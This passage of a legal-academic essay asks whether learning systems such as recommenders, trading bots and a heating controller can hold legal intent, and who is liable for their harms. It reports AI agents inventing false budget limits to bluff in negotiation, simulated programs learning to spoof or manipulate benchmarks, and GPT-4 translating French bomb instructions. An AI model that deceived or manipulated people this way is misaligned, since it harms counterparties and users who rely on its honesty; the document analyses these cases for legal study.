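Later models give users more ways to respond. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who always clicks drifts away from their original opinion, while one who clicks less and less drifts back but eventually stops using the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that users limit the drift better by adjusting how much they cut back than by following a fixed rule.

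Researchers are also trying to make the simulated users more realistic. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports that similar videos prolong viewing in its simulator, and that moving less popular ones up the list interrupts addictive patterns. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses a language model as the simulated user. The model receives a profile and a list of recent choices, then picks one item or none. This may be more realistic than a hand-written rule, but researchers still need to check it against how real people change.

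### Which kind of system platforms use

An algorithm trained to predict a user's next click gets no direct reward for changing that user, so the type of algorithm a platform uses matters. Companies publish only some information about which type they use.

Many of the recommendation systems that have been described predict users' immediate reactions. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, and TikTok's reportedly predicted viewing time, likes and comments in 2021 (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), the industry commonly trains algorithms to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then shows the item with the highest predicted chance of engagement.

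Recommenders increasingly use long-run rewards, often as an addition to an existing system. *Impatient Bandits* describes an audio app that also predicts whether a user will form a lasting listening habit. Adding this prediction increased engagement in repeated A/B tests, which compare two versions of a service on randomly chosen users. Switching completely to reinforcement learning is harder, and *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move costly and risky for existing systems. YouTube has tested reinforcement learning as one component of its recommender, and watch time changed by less than 1%, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

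Pinterest has gone further and chosen to reward a change in its users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for later engagement that now influence ranking in several parts of Pinterest's service. One rewards recommendations that lead people to use Pinterest for things beyond their established interests, a change many of them may welcome.

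The distinction between short-sighted and far-sighted systems is also blurry. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes, and in the 2020 tests, short-sighted learners behaved as if they were far-sighted once an outer process selected among them. A company creates a similar outer process when it runs several versions of its ranking algorithm and keeps the one that brings users back most often. If one version retains users by changing them, the company could adopt it without anyone knowing why it did better.

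### Experiments on real feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first to each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. The users rated all of them in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

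The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it does not show that anyone changed, but it does show that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and traced a similar mismatch to tensions within engagement itself.

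In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that re-ordered their feeds as posts arrived. For a week, it moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect to at least three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

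Neither treatment had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. If hostility doesn't raise engagement, a system rewarded for engagement isn't rewarded for creating hostility, which is a problem for the theory that algorithms learn to make people hostile. But Piccardi and colleagues say a larger study might find a small difference, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users could find and exploit gains far too small for this experiment to detect.

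The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not measurably change.

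Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

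These studies all examine how people respond to a feed. To test whether an algorithm has learned to change its users, a company could train one copy of its system with simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations and another with users whose tastes never change. If both copies promoted the same posts, the effect on users would be a side effect rather than a learned goal, a distinction that matters to the legal meaning of intent. Outsiders cannot run this test without the training code and data.

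There are simpler explanations for what X's algorithm did. It favoured popular posts, which averaged about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. Conservative activists may have been good at attracting likes. The company may also have had its own preferences.

A person's recommendations can also change lastingly without any change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a temporary boost for videos in which celebrities remind viewers to go to sleep. Users' responses to the boost can enter the system's training data and affect its recommendations after the boost ends. If the system had underestimated how much a user liked such videos, the boost would correct the estimate without changing the user's taste.

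### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

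The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone, or any program, aimed to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" still seems to make purpose relevant to how the regulator describes the technique, although the Act's preamble says that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to.

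The simulated recommender that sends left-wing users right-wing articles to harden their views might count as manipulative under this reading. But each article is genuine, the user knows it is there, and the immediate result is only a click. A regulator would have to identify a decision the user would not otherwise have made and link it to significant harm. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations in a group's average opinion would not establish either. The ban therefore does not require intent, but it still requires evidence that the feed experiments do not supply.

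Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. If the results from X apply elsewhere, switching to that version may not undo an earlier change in opinion.

### The trials over addictive design

American plaintiffs have had more success with older law. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. New Mexico had won its own case against Meta the day before, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports. In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta has since appealed, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*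 (2026) reports that the company disputes the finding that it set out to hook young people and disregarded their well-being.

The plaintiff sued for negligence, so she did not have to prove anything about the algorithm's goals. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the companies were liable because they had designed their services to be addictive. State of mind can still affect the size of an award, because California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but the relevant state of mind is that of the people who run the company.

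Lawsuits over addictive design emphasise features that the companies' own staff designed, such as endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications, more than the recommendation algorithm. This is because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and companies argue that it also protects their recommendations of those posts.

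A case that relied on the recommender alone would probably be harder to win. The plaintiff would have to show that the ranking of posts harmed her in particular, and an average change of two degrees in a large group is weak evidence about any one member. The company's records might be more useful. If an A/B test had shown that a new reward increased late-night use among teenagers, and managers kept the reward anyway, a jury could find that they knew of the risk, regardless of the algorithm's goal.

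## Can a system that does not plan have intent in the legal sense?

In the United States, an order is a spoof only if whoever placed it intended, when placing it, to cancel it. If a program learned to spoof by itself and nobody at the firm knew, only the program could have had that intent. No court could convict the program, but a regulator who could show that it had the intent could establish that spoofing took place, and then argue about which people are responsible. This intent is difficult to show because many of these programs are model-free, which means they choose actions without predicting what those actions will do.

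### The case for intent without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free learner can have intent all the same. They start from a popular distinction in psychology between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. A policy that just looks up an action resembles System 1. Much of what people do is like this too. A driver changes gear without thinking about it, yet nobody would say that the driver did it unintentionally. (Ashton and Franklin warn that psychologists disagree about whether the mind has two such systems, but the point about habits does not depend on that.)

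They then turn to a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning. Ashton and Franklin match each condition to something in a learning program:

- The program "wants" a result if its reward function scores that result above others.
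- It "believes" that an action may bring about the result if the action did so more often than the alternatives during training, and training therefore made the program more likely to choose it.
- It acts "because of" that belief in the sense that this experience produced the policy it now follows.

The heating controller fits this fairly well with respect to energy use. Its reward fell with every kilowatt-hour used. When the flat was empty in November, "off" scored better than "on", and in January the controller chose "off" because that option still had the higher stored score.

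Ashton and Franklin admit that they may be stretching the word "belief". They also consider another of Duff's tests, under which a person intends an effect if they would regard the act as a failure without it. For programs that estimate future reward, they suggest looking for something like disappointment. In Q-learning, the term in square brackets in the update formula could serve as this signal, since it is negative whenever an hour turns out worse than the table's estimate. That term would have been the same if the pipes in the empty flat had survived the frost, so by this test the controller did not intend to freeze them. The term would have been strongly negative if the meter had recorded heavy energy use with the heating off. An expert could do the same calculation for a frozen policy if somebody had kept the table of estimates.

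### Definitions written for algorithms

Duff was writing about people. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, used mainly English criminal law to write definitions that could apply to a program. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
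- It aims at the result.

The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and expects to miss still intends to kill.

In the 2021 version, an agent could meet the last condition just by passing over an action that was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as a description of how courts infer aims from conduct, but it is far too broad, because anyone who drove to work instead of staying at home would count as intending to crash. A later version instead requires that the agent would have acted differently if the action could not have produced the result.

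An agent also directly intends every step its goal requires. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it estimates that the effect is almost certain to follow from either the action or the success of its aim. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, and the bomb has only a 10% chance of working. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the plan succeeds, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

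An agent has ulterior intent if it has already committed to acting in a certain way should some foreseeable situation arise, and would then intend the result. Spoofing fits this definition because the offence depends on what the trader means to do with the order later. A frozen policy makes the commitment easy to prove, since the rule that cancels the order is in place before the order goes out. Ashton notes the awkward consequence that, under the English law of attempts, a program with a rule for committing an offence in some future situation would already be attempting it on the day of its release.

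A test based on commitment alone would also catch an honest dealer, whose program has rules for cancelling orders too. Duff's failure test could help to distinguish the dealer from a spoofer. When another trader accepts a spoofing program's order, the program's estimate of future reward should drop, because it does better without the trade. An honest dealer's program normally earns something from such a trade, so its estimate should not usually drop.

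### Ends, means and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intent through the reasons for an action. In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. More generally, an agent intends an outcome of its policy if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other policy at least as good for the agent. In simplified notation:

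expected U(π) ≤ expected U(π′, with O held fixed)

- π is the policy the agent follows, and π′ is another policy it could have followed.
- U is the agent's utility, which for a learning program we can take to be its total reward.
- O is a set of outcomes. On the right-hand side, they stay as they would have been under π even though the agent follows π′.

O must contain only what is needed to satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would still have reason to burn down the garage if the loss of the car were guaranteed, so he did not intend that loss.

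We can apply this to the earlier example of the program that loses 1,000 on one trade to raise a benchmark by 50 points. It gains 2,000 on its contracts, so it ends up 1,000 ahead. Suppose honest trading would have earned nothing. The table shows what honest trading would earn if each outcome were guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Honest trading would earn | Role of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit of 1,000 | 1,000 | End |
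| Benchmark 50 points higher | 2,000 | Means |
| Loss of 1,000 on the trade | −1,000 | Side effect |
| Loss of 2,000 for holders of the opposite contracts | 0 | Side effect |

Manipulation earns 1,000, so the program intends only the outcomes in the first two rows. The program's reward is its total profit, but the offence concerns the price. Under the definition, the program intended to move the price as well as to make the money, which would help a prosecutor. Ashton's rule about necessary steps leads to the same conclusion.

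The last row is less certain because another party pays whatever the program gains on its contracts. If an analyst models that payment as a step between the benchmark and the profit, guaranteeing the payment would let honest trading earn 2,000, and the other party's loss would count as a means. This rarely matters for market manipulation, but it could decide a fraud case in which the prosecutor had to prove intent to cause loss.

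Ward and colleagues cover only direct intent. Bob knew that the fire would destroy the car, and a court could treat that as oblique intent. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) adds oblique intent to two earlier causal definitions that also left it out. Without that addition, the definitions imply that the plane bomber did not intend to kill the passengers.

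Because a program's reasons are hard to examine directly, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. An observer guarantees the outcome in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. For the benchmark program, an expert could fix the payout at the manipulated level, retrain the program and check whether it stops overpaying. By this test, which Ward and colleagues apply to the CoinRun agents, the agent trained with coins in varied places intended to get the coin, but the agent that ran past it did not.

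The test is guaranteed to agree with the definition only if the agent finds the best policy after any change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Simple learners often fall well short of this standard, as most of the audited pricing programs did.

The observer may also change something besides the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the text's subject more prominent. An expert who alters a market simulation has to rule out the same mistake.

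### What a table leaves out

American statutes provide an objection to all of this. The *Model Penal Code* defines purpose as having the result as one's "conscious object", and nobody suggests that a table of numbers is conscious. Duff's definition omits the word "conscious", but American prosecutors must apply laws that include it.

Even without that word, a reward is not obviously a desire. A designer chooses the reward, and a frozen policy no longer receives it. The reward can also differ from what the program aims at, as it did for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

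The comparison with belief is weaker still. Each entry in a Q-learning table is a single estimate of future reward. If a manipulator stored its policy this way, the entry for overpaying would be high, but it would not show whether the cause was a rise in the benchmark or past trades that happened to go well. The program would have something like a belief that overpaying is profitable, but nothing like a belief that it moves the benchmark. Duff's second condition requires a belief about the particular result. Ashton and Franklin's argument is therefore strongest for results that the reward measures directly and weakest for the means, which matter most in manipulation cases.

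Ashton and Franklin accept that somebody outside the program has to work out which results were means, but they do not think this shows that intent was absent. They suggest, for example, that a recommender rewarded for engagement might intend to change its users' preferences if it could not otherwise achieve that engagement. But Ashton's 2021 list of what an agent needs to have intent includes a causal model for predicting the results of its actions. A model-free learner has no such model, although Ashton says that these learners plan implicitly, because their estimates carry information about later rewards. The 2025 argument therefore works only if this implicit planning is enough for intent.

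Oblique intent is harder to find than direct intent in a model-free learner, because it requires the agent to regard the side effect as almost certain. Only a model-based heating controller could have predicted the frost. Ashton expected oblique intent to be easier to prove, because a court would not have to identify the program's aim. If liability depended on what the program predicted, developers would have a reason to choose model-free learners.

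The comparison with habit is also limited, because the controller never consciously formed an intention. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that habitual acts can be intentional, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. For example, someone who locks the front door without thinking once decided to lock it.

Ashton and Franklin's largest concession is that we may be able to call a model-free learner intentional, but only if we consider it together with the environment in which it learned. This is reasonable, because the training shows what the program's choices achieved in the past. But the developer built or chose that environment, so part of what supposedly has the intent is a person's work. Timing is also a problem, because courts look for intent at the moment of the act, and anything resembling a belief in a frozen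 policy was formed earlier, perhaps months before.

A Singapore court faced a similar gap in time, between programming and trading, in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault left the exchange without market data. The programmer had set that price nine months earlier as a fallback for an empty market. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court examined what the programmer had known when writing it. The court was not satisfied that the programmer had known only a mistaken buyer would accept the price, so it refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. Nobody writes the prices in a learned policy, so the closest equivalents to the programmer's decision are the choices of reward function and training conditions.

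### Sleepwalkers and lost tempers

Automatism is a criminal defence for people who acted without awareness, and courts have acquitted defendants who acted in their sleep. If a model-free learner is like a sleepwalker, it has no intent. Ashton and Franklin raise the comparison but do not settle it. They think provocation is closer than automatism to System 1, or fast, automatic thinking. A defendant who kills after suddenly and understandably losing control has hardly deliberated, yet provocation only reduces the seriousness of the crime. Criminal law therefore already punishes some unreflective acts as intentional.

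The program, like a sleepwalker, is not aware of anything, which is what matters for the defence. But unlike a sleepwalker's, its actions depend on what similar actions achieved before, so it looks purposeful.

Automatism is not always a defence, however. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver with epilepsy had a seizure and his car killed four children. New York's highest court allowed the prosecution to go ahead because he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway. For a learning program, the comparable decision is a person's decision to deploy it.

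### How lay people judge machines

Ordinary ideas of intent matter because juries apply them. English judges, for instance, are supposed to leave the word undefined and trust the jury's good sense.

Lay people seem quite willing to attribute intent to machines. According to Ashton and Franklin, the philosopher Markus Kneer found in 2021 that people were comfortable describing an algorithm's behaviour as deceptive. Kneer describes deception, as ordinarily understood, as involving a false statement, knowledge that it is false, and an intention that someone believe it. Ashton and Franklin add that in their own experiments, then unpublished, they found only small differences between how people ascribe intent to algorithms and to humans.

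These findings are about how people use words, so they don't show that the machines have intentions. But they suggest that jurors will readily accept an expert's statement that a program "wanted" the price to rise. Ashton and Franklin also mention a known bias, the Knobe effect, in which people are more willing to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. Jurors might therefore decide that the heating controller meant to freeze the flat, even though both Duff's failure test and Ward and colleagues' definition would rule that out.

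### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should judge the people behind an AI program by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone actually thought, instead of looking for intent in the program. In their view, current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and if liability depended on intent, companies could escape it by using a program instead of an employee.

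They describe two ways of doing this. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold those who design, maintain and use the program to a standard such as reasonable care. The people responsible for a program would have to act reasonably even where a human defendant would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

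Ayres and Balkin justify this stricter treatment by arguing that the reasons for protecting people do not apply to programs. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists because people who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet even when they have something true to say. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

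That is true of the program but less so of the firm that runs it. A bank might withdraw from honest trading if it risked liability for every order that foreseeably moved a price. DRW, the firm that won its case over bids in a settlement window, could certainly have foreseen that its bids would raise the settlement price. A presumption that traders intend foreseeable results would make it hard to distinguish DRW from the benchmark manipulator. English law adopted a similar presumption for people in *DPP v Smith* (1961) but soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

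Reasonable care is the better of Ayres and Balkin's two methods, at least in civil cases. It works easily for the frozen flat, because a court need not decide whether the controller had any intent. Spoofing is harder, because a firm can take reasonable care to prevent it only if the firm knows which orders count as spoofs, and American law defines those by intent. Someone must therefore either define intent for programs, as Ashton tries to, or rewrite the offence so that it doesn't require intent.

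### Intent as a legal tool

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reject both the claim that programs cannot have legal intent and the proposal to make them legal persons. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a report of what was in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man said he had been joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court enforced the sale because his conduct had looked serious. American courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by treating the knowledge and intent of employees as the company's own.

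Gervais and Nay would let a court treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to a human or corporate principal. They list five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues an objective, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A system could meet the standard in a negligence or product liability case but fail it in a criminal one. They would not attribute criminal intent to the program, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.

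They support the argument with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server with user authentication despite four obstacles: missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and corrupted settings. Gervais and Nay varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. It completed the task most often when all four obstacles were present, apparently because it then abandoned its approach and tried something new. Gervais and Nay do not report the success rates or name the model.

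In the other experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and get access to the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. They reached agreement every time, typically in under half the permitted rounds. Without being told to bluff, the agents also invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

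Gervais and Nay say that the experiments took place in controlled conditions, tested only some aspects of autonomy and do not establish consciousness or moral agency. Another reason for caution is that the experimenters gave the agent its goal in plain words, so the absence of drift may show only that it followed instructions. Persistence alone is also a poor sign of intent, since the heating controller would save energy for 50 winters without drifting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system made the first assessment of AI behaviour.

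The bluffing result matters more for the law, because a company that has read about it can hardly call a bluffing program unforeseeable. But both experiments used agents that can write out their reasoning and revise a plan, so they provide no evidence about whether a table of prices can have intent.

Attribution also depends on finding a principal. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) likewise proposes a legal fiction for tracing blame through an AI system that is not a legal person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a less optimistic paper by Shruti Rajagopalan. She argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. AI agents, by contrast, sometimes act with no identifiable human in a responsible position.

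This is less of a problem for simple learning systems. Somebody bought the pricing program, connected it to the shop and collects the profit. The harder problem is that this person may not have had the state of mind the offence requires. A court can treat the program's trades as the firm's trades, but if the statute requires intent or recklessness, the prosecutor must still prove what somebody at the firm intended or knew.

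## Who is liable under existing law when no person intended the harm?

The neighbour below the frozen flat can sue without proving that anyone intended the flood. The neighbour can sue the maker of the heating controller in negligence and product liability, and would probably succeed. A negligence claim is also available against the property company that installed the controller. People who overpay because of a pricing program, or lose money because a trading program moved a benchmark, have much weaker claims under these doctrines, which mainly cover physical injury and property damage.

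### What reasonable care required

A negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed a duty of care and the damage was of a foreseeable kind. The duty is easy to establish here. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case about a car with a defective wheel, American courts have accepted that a manufacturer can owe a duty to people who never dealt with it. A landlord must also take reasonable care that water from one flat does not damage another. The controller's goal is irrelevant to whether a duty exists, because the duties belong to the people who made and installed it.

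To decide whether a defendant took enough care, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L

- B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution.
- P is the probability of harm without it.
- L is the size of the loss.

On the earlier figures, a frost rule costs €15 a winter and prevents an expected loss of €100, so leaving it out was careless. Testing would have cost even less. If simulating an empty flat in January cost €5,000 and the maker sold 10,000 controllers, the test would have added 50 cents to the cost of each.

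The maker might reply that rival learning controllers have no frost rule either. A similar defence failed in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after the crews of two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care.

The maker's best precedent is *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), which also involved frost. A plug in a water main had worked for 25 years until an exceptionally severe winter, when water escaped and flooded a house. The company won because it had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead a prudent person to expect. A maker could rely on this case if the temperature had fallen to −35 °C in a mild climate, but not if it had fallen to −12 °C where that happens every few winters.

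The controller's goal affects what a careful maker should look for. A worn switch fails rarely and at random, so a maker could test hundreds without seeing a failure. Because leaving the heating off scores well, the controller does it in every flat that produces the same readings, so one well-chosen test would expose the fault. The maker could choose that test by asking what the reward function leaves out.

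The law requires less of the property company, which bought what looked like an ordinary thermostat. In the first winter, it might be enough for the company to follow the manual. But if one flat flooded in December and the company was still running the same controllers in the other flats in January, it would be careless.

### What published experiments make foreseeable

Courts judge negligence by what the defendant could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), spinal anaesthetics had paralysed two patients at an English hospital in 1947. The hospital stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Nobody knew of this danger in 1947, so the hospital was not negligent. But a textbook warned of it in 1951, and Lord Justice Denning said that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning could expect to be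 found negligent.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, a US federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, keep up with scientific discoveries about it and test what it sells.

Experiments with learning systems can make a harm foreseeable. In 2010, a developer selling a trading program rewarded for profit could plausibly say that nobody had seen such a program learn to spoof. A developer selling a similar program now would find that hard to say, because a program learned to spoof in Byrd's 2023 simulation. If a kind of reward has repeatedly produced a kind of harm, later developers should expect it.

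Goal-directedness strengthens this argument because people can predict goal-directed behaviour from the goal, even in situations the program has never encountered. Someone who knew that the controller was saving energy could have predicted what it would do in an empty flat. This weakens a company's claim that nobody could have predicted how its program acted. Such predictions fail if the program has learned a different goal from the one in its reward function, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. But that kind of failure is now well known, as is the remedy of varying the training conditions.

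The maker can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open and unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so it did not matter that nobody would have expected an explosion. American courts often reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless.

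For the frozen flat, the type of harm is water damage from burst pipes, which any landlord could foresee. The maker would not escape liability merely because it had failed to foresee how the long weekends in November, the coarse temperature bands and the shared row of the table would combine to cause it.

The line between type and detail isn't always clear, however. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker lost a claim for burns. A cover had slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, and shortly afterwards an unexpected chemical reaction made the liquid erupt. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

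A lawyer who relies on an experiment therefore has to describe the harm at a sensible level of generality, for example that separate pricing programs rewarded for profit may settle on prices above the competitive level. It is foreseeable that some learning system will damage something its designer left out of the reward, but that description is too general to guide precautions. A prediction that two Q-learning programs with 15 prices each will charge about 1.78 is too narrow. Economists disagree about whether the programs deter undercutting, but this hardly matters for foreseeability, because both sides find that buyers pay more.

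The experiments in which simulated recommenders changed their users are weak evidence of what a real platform would do, because researchers built the simulations so that users could change. The results still give a platform good reason to test its own system. This may be the main practical effect of publishing them, since a claimant can argue that the developer should have run a particular test and then show what it would have found.

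Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, distinguishes professional developers and operators, who must meet the standard of experts in their field, from ordinary users. A shopkeeper who rents a pricing program would not be negligent for missing an article in an economics journal. Publication is also weaker evidence of recklessness than of negligence, because recklessness requires that the defendant was actually aware of the risk. An email in which an engineer sent the article to a manager would be better evidence of that awareness.

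Hindsight can make a harm look more foreseeable than it was, because researchers have published so many simulations that a claimant can probably find one resembling almost any failure. A court should ask how closely the simulation's reward, available actions and setting matched those of the product, and whether a competent developer would have come across the work before the sale.

### Whose knowledge counts

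*Quoine v B2C2*, the case about cryptocurrency sold at 250 times the market rate, is the leading decision on what people know when their software acts. It concerned contract law, so it does not govern a negligence claim, but the judges had to deal with the same problem, that a person may not have known what a program would later do.

At the trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared the trading software to a kitchen blender. A court would ask what the cook intended to find out why a blender is running. Because trading software acts long after anyone has touched it, the court looked instead to the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant code. The judge did not decide how the law should treat a program that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

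On appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) extended the period in which knowledge of a mistake counts up to the moment of the contract. This covers a programmer, or a person running the program, who learns of a mistake after the programming and lets the program continue in order to profit from it. The court also held that the programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as he knew, or should have known, of that type of mistake and was trying to take advantage of it.

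Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The seller had in fact emailed the exchange the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and thought people who use them should not have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

The majority's approach suits programs whose output somebody wrote, but the programmer of a learned policy may never have thought about its output. The difficulty is greater if the program varies its response to the same input, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind would then count. For learned behaviour, the appeal judgment is most useful where it considers the person running the program, who may discover what it has learned and leave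 it running. Mance's test would be easier to apply because it does not depend on what anyone knew in advance.

The trial judge also listed precautions that the exchange had failed to take, such as an alert for a failed price feed and a circuit breaker to block orders at abnormal prices. Nobody had sued the exchange for negligence, but a claimant in a negligence case would want to prove much the same failures.

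### The controller as a defective product

In a product liability claim, the neighbour has less to prove about the maker's conduct. The neighbour can prove a design defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative, namely a controller with a minimum temperature like the one on Google's thermostat. Courts in some states, including California, also accept proof that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The neighbour never bought or used the controller, but American courts generally let bystanders sue.

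Lawyers could disagree about what counts as the "design" of a learning product. The maker chose the reward function, the temperature bands and the lack of any safety limit, but nobody chose the 480 numbers in the table. The neighbour might therefore argue that the controller had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from what the maker intended. This would help the neighbour because even perfect care is no defence to such a claim. But the argument is weak, since the controller worked as designed. It is better to treat what it learned as a result of the maker's choices.

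Tests of the controller's goal can help prove such a claim. Suppose an expert adds a penalty for indoor temperatures below 5 °C, narrows the temperature bands and retrains the controller on winter weather. If it then heats the empty flat, the expert has shown that an alternative design would have prevented the damage to the ceiling. The neighbour does not need to prove that the original controller had a goal in any deeper sense.

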